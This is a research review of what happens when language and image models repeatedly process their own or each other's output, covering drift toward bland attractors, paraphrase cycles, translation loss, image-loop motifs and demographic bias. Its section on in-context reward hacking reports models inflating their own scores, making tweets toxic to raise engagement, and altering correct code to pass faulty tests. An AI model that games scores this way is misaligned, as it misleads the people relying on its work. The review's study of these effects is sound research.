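Perez and colleagues tested temperature on the smaller Llama 3 model. Raising it strengthened attraction when the model was asked to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when it was asked to continue the text. They suggest that a higher temperature makes the model follow the instruction and the source text less closely, which has little effect when the task is already open-ended.

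Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions, which are trained to predict text but not fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the attractor for toxicity but barely moved it, so the base models' chains also drifted toward low toxicity. Safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that developers may already have filtered the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that most writing is not abusive, so a chain that loses its original subject will probably end up with a polite one, as the theory of convergence to priors would predict.

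When the task was to take inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but much more toxic text after nine. Anyone choosing the less toxic model from single outputs would therefore have chosen the wrong one for longer chains. When the researchers alternated the two models within a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the separate models.

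The models in this experiment are small or old by current standards. The two with the weakest attractors, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama 3, were among the more capable, so better models might stay closer to the source. The toxicity classifier is also a narrow measure of harm, since a polite threat or a confident lie can score close to zero. Mistral-7B sometimes filled its continuations with long runs of hashtags, which the researchers removed before the main analysis, so the published averages understate how often those chains became repetitive.

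### Facts lost in translation

None of the four measures would detect a false statement. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested for false statements in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by having models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, six other languages, and 450 documents from news reports, book summaries and film scripts. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each result into claims and checked them against the original.

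In one chain through Thai, the original article was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50 rounds, the bus was the victim and received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it and caused an explosion. By round 100, the bus had become a small car. A text can thus become more dramatic while losing its facts, though this is only one example.

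Accuracy fell fastest in chains that went through Thai, while French was among the languages with the slowest loss. On news articles, both models lost accuracy roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues attribute these differences to how much of each language was in the models' training data and how closely it resembles English.

Chains that combined languages did worst. When each round included French and Thai, and one of the two models, picked at random, did each translation, the accuracy score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, where 1 means that every claim is correct. Almost all the loss of accuracy occurred in the first ten rounds.

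Mohamed and colleagues tested two ways to limit distortion, using Llama and 30 news articles. The first was to lower the temperature. When Llama translated the articles through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, perhaps because the text had entered a short cycle of the kind Geng and colleagues found. At a temperature of 1, accuracy was still falling at the end of the chain. This result suggests that distortion can stop early under favourable conditions, although the researchers call it unavoidable.

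The second was to write stricter prompts. The simplest prompt only asked for a translation. The standard one told the model that it was a translation expert and had to preserve all the original meaning. The strictest prompt gave the task, the objective and a list of guidelines, including a rule to preserve the meaning entirely. Stricter prompts preserved more of the facts and wording.

This fits the finding that looser tasks have stronger attractors, since in both cases a tighter instruction kept the text closer to its source. However, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may inflate how much of it survives. A strict prompt helps someone who needs a faithful translation, but it can hide the tendencies that a researcher wants to measure.

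### A hundred relays and a human reader

*Lost Before Translation* used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and tracked more kinds of content. Each copy of the model received a text from "an AI agent" and was told to share the important parts with the next one. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text. They describe the instruction as neutral, but asking for the "important parts" encourages the model to select and shorten.

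One starting text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 facts and other details. On average, about nine of these survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps. Allport and Postman called this kind of loss levelling.

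The clearest evidence of an attractor comes from ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners. They made the same claims with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their initial confidence scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the averages for all ten were within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4. Low scores had risen and high scores had fallen, which is stronger evidence of an attractor than a flat regression line.

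Emotional intensity converged less closely. The researchers wrote five posts announcing a career change, ranging from flat to ecstatic, and scored their intensity from 1 to 7. All five became calmer, and the two most intense lost more than 3 points each. But the five final averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.7, and the second most intense post ended calmer than one that had been mildly emotional. *Lost Before Translation* compares the process to a thermostat, which suggests a more uniform endpoint than these scores show.

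A balanced text about data privacy lost viewpoints as well as details. On average, 0.9 of its three original viewpoints remained. Numbered lists and analytical frameworks replaced descriptions of what different people believe. The count relied on keywords, so it may have missed viewpoints that the model had reworded. However, readers also found that the final version presented multiple perspectives less fairly than the original.

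About 200 people took part in each reader study. The processed versions had gone through one more rewrite for a human reader after the chain ended. Readers of the library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly with the original and 42% with the processed version. Only 2% of those who read the processed version knew how many jobs the project would create.

The increase in credibility came from the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the processed versions of the very cautious text 0.6 points more credible than the original, and those of the very confident text 0.9 points more credible. The researchers had deliberately made those originals too hesitant or too boastful, so moderating them may have improved them. For other texts, readers rated the processed library article as less informative and the processed emotional posts as less genuine. These results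 don't show that people generally trust a text more after many models have passed it on.

### Fidelity in newer models

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how accurately stronger models preserve a document in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work, along with pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. Each instruction began a new session, which received the edited document from the previous one. A perfect model would return the original document after ten such pairs.

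None of the models came close to this on average. The table gives the percentage similarity to the original for the best three models and two others whose scores diverged. Similarity was measured differently for each field, so that a wrong quantity in a recipe counted heavily but a harmless change of format did not.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
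| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, and say they compound over time. In these averages, though, the losses slow down. If Claude 4.6 Opus had kept losing 5.8% of what remained with each pair of edits, it would have ended at about 55, not 73. Part of the reason may be that most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so the models had to repeat some of them. Results also depended on the type of document, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the content of Python code almost perfectly.

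In a simpler task, strong models can avoid most of the loss. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had each model reissue a complete message in the same format for the next one. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the information tested by questions survived six hand-offs. Most of the remaining loss occurred when the first model wrote the message, except when the messages were in free prose. Six steps is a short chain, but the contrast with the editing experiment makes sense because copying a message requires far fewer decisions than reorganising a ledger. Accuracy in a chain therefore seems to depend on the task at each step as well as the model's capability.

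### Why early chains kept bad news and later ones became milder

The 2023 chains favoured bad news, whereas the later ones lost almost all their toxicity. Both findings can be true because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Perez and colleagues scored how rude the whole text was. For example, a warning that a shoe can sprain ankles is negative but not toxic. A summary that kept only that warning would show a bias toward threats on the first measure and near-zero toxicity on the second.

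The tasks also differed. A model that summarises a text has to choose which events to keep, and bad events may seem more important to the story. A model that takes inspiration from a text can replace the events. Perez and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the same models, given the same starting texts, ended with more positive writing in the two looser tasks than in the rephrasing task.

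*Lost Before Translation* also compares results within a single model. The researchers wrote five posts about a career change, each expressing a different emotion, and had an AI judge identify the main emotion after 100 relays. They then asked the model to share the result with a human reader and had the judge identify the main emotion in that version too. The table shows how often the original emotion was still the main one.

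| Original emotion | After 100 relays | After one rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety survived the relays almost as reliably as bad news survived the summaries in 2023. A single rewrite under a new instruction then changed most of the anxious posts, usually into hopeful ones, and so had more effect on anxiety than 100 repetitions of the old instruction. The intended reader may not be the only reason, because the new instruction also left out the phrase about sharing the important parts. Disgust is an exception, since it had mostly turned into hope or anxiety long before the rewrite.

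Differences in training probably matter too. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares story continuations by models and by human writers, and attributes a loss of emotional variety to post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. But training is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with 2023, because Perez and colleagues found that toxicity fell in GPT-3.5, which belongs to the same generation as the ChatGPT of early 2023, and in base models, which have had no post-training.

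Chain length probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because most of the selection in the 2023 experiments happened in the first step, and toxicity in the longer chains also fell quickly. The starting texts may matter more. The 2023 stories contained bad events that a summary might need, whereas an insult in a social media comment is easy to remove without losing the point. Perez and colleagues did not include a summarising task, so their results don't show whether their models would also have favoured bad news when shortening the 2023 stories.

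## Loops in which a model works on its own output

A chain can settle on one level of toxicity or one length while its wording keeps changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the wording itself in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, paraphrase a text and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in all. The starting texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. The models soon began to alternate between two forms, even though most sentences can be reworded in a great many ways.

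One starting sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In GPT-4o-mini's seventh version, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" the majority from dominating the minority. In the eighth, it "acts as a protection to stop" the majority from overpowering the minority. The ninth version used "safeguard" again.

### A measure of alternation

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between two versions by edit distance, $d$. This is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled so that 0 means the texts are identical. If $T_i$ is the version after round $i$ and $M$ is the number of rounds, their periodicity score is

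$$\tau = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=1}^{M-2} \bigl(1 - d(T_{i+2}, T_i)\bigr)$$

The score is 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, it was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The edit distance between a text and a direct paraphrase of it was about 0.68, so versions no more alike than that would score 0.32.

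A text that stops changing also scores 1, so $\tau$ alone cannot show that a text is alternating. Wang and colleagues therefore compared every version with every other. Odd-numbered versions resembled each other, as did even-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more. Models with higher scores tended to stay closer to the original meaning, and most of the loss of meaning came in the first round.

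### Why the loop turns back

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. The perplexity of each new paraphrase, given the one before, fell quickly and then levelled off. With GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs, it reached 1.19, or a probability of about 84% for a typical token.

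Wang and colleagues also calculated perplexity in reverse, measuring how predictable the earlier version was given the later one. Reverse perplexity began high and fell to about the same level as forward perplexity. By the end of a run, the model could turn form A into form B as easily as B into A, and it rarely produced anything else.

They argue that this happens because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, so a model that turns B back into A is still following the instruction. The model is also less likely to leave the text unchanged, because the instruction is to produce a new version each time.

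To test the idea, they tried other tasks on paragraphs. The score was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. These results support the argument less well than they seem to. In the style and translation tasks, the program alternated between two opposite instructions, so the text was bound to alternate too, and those two scores show only that it returned to nearly the same wording each time. Polishing and simplifying are not obviously reversible, since a polished text should not become rough again, and their high scores may partly come from texts that had stopped changing.

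Negation is a better example of a reversible task. By the third step of Tacheny's summarise-and-negate run, the sentences no longer mentioned music and had turned to philosophy. Tacheny classed this run as exploratory, meaning it wandered without settling. When the same model repeatedly paraphrased the same starting sentence, the run converged.

However, in the sentences Tacheny printed from step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence presents reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one presents it as fixed, objective or ordered. For example, step 48 has "Chaos reigns supreme" and step 49 has "Order prevails". Tacheny's method could not detect this cycle because it looked for consecutive sentences with similar meanings, and negation makes consecutive sentences contradict each other. The instruction did change the outcome, as Tacheny concluded, but it seems to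 have replaced one stable region of meaning with two opposed ones. Tacheny ran each instruction only once, so the result may not hold for other sentences or models.

### How far the selection rule produces the cycles

Wang and colleagues generated ten candidate paraphrases in each round and carried forward the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This makes a loop much more predictable. Suppose the most probable paraphrase has a 20% chance of appearing in any one draw. A loop with one draw per round selects it 20% of the time. With ten independent draws, it has a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of appearing at least once, and the loop always selects it when it appears. The loop therefore behaves much as it would under greedy decoding, even though each draw is random.

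When Wang and colleagues instead chose among the candidates at random, periodicity fell with little loss of meaning. Choosing the least probable candidate also reduced periodicity, but lost more of the meaning. The main periodicity scores are therefore higher than they would be for an ordinary chatbot, which writes one answer at a time.

Geng and colleagues used no such rule and counted only word-for-word repeats. Over 50 rounds of rephrasing, greedy decoding usually led to a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps, while sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences. When they used whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon, but individual sentences often came back. Their method would classify a loop that alternates between two forms with small random variations as diverse, while Wang and colleagues would classify it as periodic.

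Tacheny's paraphrasing run contains an example of such hovering. The program drew only one rewrite per step, at a temperature of 0.8, and never produced the same sentence twice in a row. From step 3 to step 13, the model wrote that music bridges cultural divides in every odd-numbered version and that it transcends cultural boundaries in every even-numbered one. At step 14 the model used neither phrase, and the alternation ended. Cycles can therefore arise without the selection rule, though the rule probably makes them sharper and longer-lasting.

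### What breaks the cycles

Several remedies had little effect. The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four differently worded prompts at random each round, and when they rotated among four models. Paraphrases by other models also became steadily more predictable to Llama3-8B, which suggests that the models share preferred wordings. Raising the temperature up to 1.5 made successive versions differ more but did not remove the cycle, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. If the selection rule still applied, it would have discarded many of the unusual candidates that a high temperature produces.

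A long prompt asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure worked better, reducing GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. When the model was given its previous version as well as the current one and had to make the new text differ from both, it cycled through three forms instead of two. It could avoid its last two versions by returning to the one before them.

Wang and colleagues also edited 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. If they compared the texts after editing, the edits themselves would account for part of the drop.

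Kaplanski found that a brief disturbance often failed to redirect loops in which each output replaces the last. When a foreign passage appeared in the model's input for one step but did not become the next text, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different region of meaning. When the passage did replace the text, nearly all runs ended in a different region, as expected, since the loop had in effect restarted from a different text.

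### Loops that are supposed to improve the text

Paraphrasing can continue indefinitely because no version has to be better than the last, whereas a model told to improve a text has a reason to stop once the text needs no further improvement. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. The prompt told the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving all the technical content.

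At a temperature of zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. The first revision altered about 6% of the text and the last altered almost nothing. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts went through at least one round unchanged, but the model still altered 44% in the final round. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping such loops once the edits have stayed small for a few rounds.

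To stop at the right point, the model must recognise when nothing is wrong. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, tested this on 800 programs that people had submitted to coding competitions, some correct and some faulty. They told two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, that each program might or might not contain bugs. In one version of the task, the model fixed only the most important bug it found, if any, and then received the edited program with no record of earlier changes. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

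For programs that started out correct, with Gemini at a temperature of zero, each round broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. If those rates stayed constant, the share of working programs, $w$, would level off where as many were breaking as recovering:

$$0.293\,w = 0.062\,(1-w)$$

This gives a share of about 17%, even though every program worked at the start. Rewriting the whole file each time did less harm. With that method, Gemini repaired faulty programs at a rate of 10% per round and broke them again at a rate of 7%.

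Many of the loops with small edits ended in cycles. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation and put it back in the next round. Both times, its written explanation contradicted the edit. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to report no bugs, so a model can alternate without being told to make changes if it keeps finding something to change.

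Wang-Lin and colleagues found further evidence for this inside Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how its internal activity differed between programs it classified with high confidence as faulty and those it classified with high confidence as correct, then used the difference to adjust the model as it worked. When they pushed the activity toward "correct", the model stopped editing entirely, which left all the programs unchanged, including the faulty ones.

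### When a model rates its own work

Whether a revised text is better depends on who judges it. Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare three versions of ten abstracts. It chose the final version every time and gave it full marks for clarity, concision and scientific style. But no human readers took part, and earlier work gives reasons to doubt ratings by models, at least when a model judges its own text.

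Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate themselves. Each model translated a sentence, listed and scored the errors in its translation, and used that feedback to write a new one, for up to ten rounds. It kept a new version only if its own score had improved. Self-bias is the average gap between a model's score for its own work, $\hat{\theta}_i$, and the true score, $\theta_i$, over $n$ texts:

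$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

Scores ran from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one, so the largest possible bias was 25. To check their automatic measure, the researchers had a graduate student score 50 Yoruba-to-English translations for each model, before and after refinement. The table shows the bias calculated from that student's scores.

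| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations did not measurably improve. One sentence was about mice that had once had diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 first translated this as four healthy rats developing diabetes, which reversed the meaning. Two revisions changed the phrasing slightly, replacing "added" with "elaborated", but left the error in place. The score GPT-4 gave its translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

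Part of this inflation would occur even if the model had no preference for its own writing. Any score contains some error, and a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions will tend to keep those that the model has overrated. Selecting by an unreliable score can inflate ratings even without repeated revision. In another test by Xu and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B wrote several translations at once and chose the one it scored highest. Its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that, for a broad class of such methods, selecting more strongly by an imperfect score first raises true quality and then lowers it.

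The texts in Xu and colleagues' loops became more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, but they did not become more accurate. Readers similarly found the relayed articles more polished but less informative.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to training, but reward hacking can also happen in a loop where the model's parameters never change. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging, using simulated people as the audience. The tweets became more toxic as a side effect.

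Toxicity instead fell in Perez and colleagues' chains, which had no such goal. A goal can evidently overcome a model's tendency to write mildly. But the audience in the tweet experiment was simulated, so it does not show that real people would have found the toxic tweets more engaging.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a separate team, Pan, He and colleagues, looked for a failure on the main goal rather than a side effect. They used 23 personal essays from college applications. For five rounds, one copy of a model judged each essay, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy revised it. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the others.

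With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. The human graders saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising toward the end.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the preceding discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. That cannot be the full explanation, since the third copy was also the same model and was not misled. The discussion in the judge's context seems to have mattered too. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. With so few essays, though, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

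Better feedback can make a loop useful again. When Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-assessment with error reports from a program that had access to a correct translation, quality improved and bias fell. GPT-4 then translated the mice example correctly. These test conditions are more favorable than ordinary use, because a user who already had a correct translation would not need another. When the models assessed their own output, the largest LLaMA2 model's bias stopped growing after about five rounds, but the two smaller versions' bias kept rising.

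Incorrect outside feedback can also do harm. *COBALT* (2026) describes experiments in which models wrote code over several rounds and received some incorrect test results. The models could change only their own programs, not the tests. Even the latest models often changed correct code to satisfy the faulty tests.

### Escalation and collapse in one conversation

Anthropic ran a much simpler loop on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of partners in April 2026. A user sent only the word "hi", over and over, so nearly all the material in the context came from the model's own replies.

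According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the conversations followed a fairly consistent course. For about seven turns the model remarked on the repetition and seemed confused by it. It then adopted a format, such as a story, a newsletter or a series of facts about numbers, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, a tower gained a floor with every "hi" until it passed Mars and Saturn. In another, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront the villain "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Many of the stories built to a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

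The output became more elaborate, not more toxic or harmful, and ended in near-total repetition. The first 50 turns show only the escalation, and the last few show only the repetition. The evidence is descriptive. Anthropic gives no measurements of length or complexity, and the model itself wrote several of the published summaries.

The escalation may come from plans that the model had already written into the conversation. In one case it had announced a "haiku at 15, screenplay at 20, Transcendence at 50". Once such a schedule is in the context, staying consistent with it means producing something grander at each milestone. The repeated message does not determine the outcome by itself, since other Claude models responded to it differently. In informal tests, Claude Opus 4 gave facts about each number, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then replied only "[No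 response]".

The collapse resembles a simpler effect called self-reinforcement, in which a model assigns a higher probability to a phrase the more often it has appeared in the context. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A few emoji replies in a row could make another emoji the most likely reply, and each new one would strengthen the pattern. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the long escalation before the collapse.

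*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that self-reinforcement is stronger for sentences that were already probable. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, so it makes the problem worse. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that random sampling weakens the effect considerably.

Wang and colleagues also attribute their paraphrasing cycles to self-reinforcement, but the token-level effect cannot explain them directly. In their main experiment the model saw only the latest version, so the context held no earlier copies to reinforce. The loop returned to an old wording because that wording was the model's most probable paraphrase of the current one.

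## Loops of image generation and image description

Hintze and colleagues built a loop that alternated between text and pictures. Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, made a picture from a sentence. LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the generator's next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

One run started with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a peace deal. According to the press release reproduced by Milton in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the 100th a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. The peace deal probably disappeared at the first description, since a picture of a man in a suit does not show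 it.

The researchers had a language model write 100 starting sentences. To make these differ as much as possible, a program then tried 2,000 times to replace the least distinctive sentence with a more unusual one. The researchers ran each sentence at seven temperatures for the describing model, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

By the end, the average embedding distance from the starting sentence was about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. The starting sentences, which the program had selected for being unlike each other, were about 0.90 apart, so the final descriptions were almost as far from their starting sentences as unrelated sentences are from each other. The distance between one description and the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

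Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night, palatial rooms and sports scenes. Every group contained runs from across the temperature range. They call the result "visual elevator music" and suggest that it reflects the stock photographs and tourist pictures in the training data. They did not vary the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

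### Are there really twelve motifs?

The number 12 comes from k-means clustering, which assigns every item to the group with the nearest centre. The user chooses the number of groups, and the program returns that many even if the items are evenly scattered. Hintze and colleagues chose the number by finding the point after which adding more groups improved the fit only a little.

This method suggested roughly 15 to 20 groups for the 100 runs at a single temperature, but only 12 for all 700 runs together. The researchers interpret the lower number as evidence that runs at different temperatures ended in the same places, but if those 100 runs had really ended in at least 15 separate groups, adding 600 more could not have reduced the number. The 12 groups are better understood as a rough summary than as a count of attractors. Some are also very broad, such as one that combines landscapes and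 animals.

The pictures are better evidence. The final images from the 100 runs at a temperature of 0.9 include several similar bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows, which makes some convergence likely but does not show how many runs converged. For that, the researchers would need to show that the final images were more alike than the early ones.

The instruction for LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have contributed. A model following it would tend to mention dramatic light and ornate detail, which the generator would then draw, and the 50-word limit left little room for other content. Hintze and colleagues explored longer descriptions but could not compare the results, because embedding distances behave differently for texts of different lengths.

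The study also tested other models, pairing each of four image generators with each of four describing models and running each pair 40 times. It measured drift as the distance between consecutive descriptions, which shows how much the text changed at each step but not where the run ended. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in this measure, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. About 85% of the variance was unrelated to either choice. The describing model also wrote the texts being compared, so its habits of wording could affect the score even if the pictures stayed the same. The final images again fell into similar groups, with slight differences between pairs of models.

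It is also unclear how stable the end states are. The article reports in its main results that in runs of 1,000 rounds, the loop seemed to keep reproducing the image it had reached by round 100. But its limitations section mentions "occasional transitions between states", and Hintze was more definite in the press release, which describes sudden switches to a different generic motif after several hundred rounds. The researchers did not analyse these longer runs systematically. If the switches are common, the loop stays at one motif for a long time but eventually leaves it, much as a chain of Bayesian learners can keep one hypothesis for many steps before changing to another.

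### A similar loop that did not converge

Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a comparable loop in which GPT-4o described each image and DALL-E 3 generated the next from that description. They started from 60 photographs, ten each of people, elephants, trains, apples, toilets and fire hydrants, and continued each run until it had 40 images, including the original.

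One run began with a photograph of a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. The child had disappeared by the fifth generated image. Later the sky filled with colour, and by the 19th image robed figures stood in a circle beneath a giant mandala surrounded by planets and galaxies. This is closer to escalation than to blandness, although Conde and colleagues did not measure how dramatic the images became. They used DALL-E 3 on its default "vivid" setting, which favours dramatic pictures.

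The original subject was still present in 68% of images after ten rounds, 50% after 20 and 40% at the end. People, trains and apples appeared in about 80% of images when averaged over whole runs, but fire hydrants appeared in only 28%. Toilets appeared in about half, yet the toilet runs changed least from step to step by the researchers' similarity measures. The model tended to keep the bathroom and leave out the toilet. A loop can therefore look stable on a similarity score even after losing its original subject.

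Conde and colleagues report "cycles" in 95% of runs. They use the word for stretches of at least four consecutive steps with above-median similarity, not for alternation between states. If similarity varied randomly from step to step, about three-quarters of runs of this length would contain at least one such stretch.

They also checked whether images from different runs became more alike, a comparison that is missing for the 12 motifs. Similarity between runs stayed almost constant, both for the images and for the words in the descriptions. The image measure compares visual detail, so it could give a low score to two different lighthouses, but if the runs had converged on the same subject, their descriptions should have had more words in common.

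The length of the descriptions could explain why one loop converged and the other did not. GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens, so it could pass on unusual details that a 50-word description would omit. The models also differed, and the runs were shorter. Some runs with newer systems do settle. In *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), for instance, a loop with GPT-4o's own image generator ended with a dog in a frame.

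The two studies also seem to differ on which half of the loop matters more, though their findings can both be true. Conde and colleagues found that a generated image matched its description slightly less well than a description matched its image, so slightly more was lost in generation. Hintze and colleagues found that swapping the describing model made more difference than swapping the generator. These findings are compatible because a step may lose a lot of information whichever model performs it.

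Keeping the original picture available seems to prevent much of the drift. In *Learning How to Ask*, Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V compare each new picture with the original and correct the description before the next round. In their example, the picture stayed recognisably the same for 20 rounds. When they started with the words "a happy day" instead of a picture, the images moved from a wedding shoot to a walk in a garden. Both scenes fit the words, so comparing them with the original text could not have ruled either out. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) turns the picture-based setup into a test where one model sees a target picture and directs another toward it over several turns.

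### Who appears in the pictures

If a description does not mention a person's age, sex or ethnicity, the image generator has to choose them. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) studied these choices with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a newer version of LLaVA. The study used thousands of photographs from PHASE, which shows people in everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, which consists of close-ups of faces. The researchers prompted LLaVA to describe only the person's activity or emotion, and most descriptions used neutral words such as "person" or "they".

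The table shows the percentage of people who appeared female before and after one round of description and generation.

| Photographs | Original | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (PHASE) | 9 | 20 |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | 23 | 66 |
| Happiness (PHASE) | 50 | 77 |
| Happiness (RAF-DB) | 59 | 92 |

People also came to look younger. In the dance and music pictures, the share who appeared young rose from 33% to 86%. Changes in apparent ethnicity depended on the emotion. In the RAF-DB pictures of happiness, the share of people who appeared Black rose from 8% to 20%, while the share who appeared Asian fell from 16% to under 1%. In those of disgust, the share who appeared white rose from 84% to 99%.

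Some of these changes fit common stereotypes, such as the association of happiness with women. The sports result contradicts one, because exaggerating the stereotype of sport as male would have produced fewer women. The generator seems to have replaced the people in the photographs with its own default for each kind of scene.

The generated faces did not always preserve the emotion either. A LLaVA model identified happiness in 84% of the original happy faces from RAF-DB but in only 53% of the generated ones.

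The large experiments used a single round, so they measure the size of the first step and not how bias accumulates. In small tests of five rounds, consecutive outputs soon became similar, so Dogan and colleagues expected little further change. Part of the difference could also come from the labelling, because the labels for the original photographs came with the collections, while a LLaVA model labelled the generated images.

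### Copying a picture over and over

Some loops use no description. In spring 2025, ChatGPT users began asking it to make an exact replica of a picture, then an exact replica of the replica, and so on. Know Your Meme's *Replicate This Image 100 Times* traces the trend to a post on X in late March. In a video that the Daily Dot says had 9.1 million views, a white woman's skin gradually darkens and her hair changes texture until the picture shows a Black woman who looks nothing like her.

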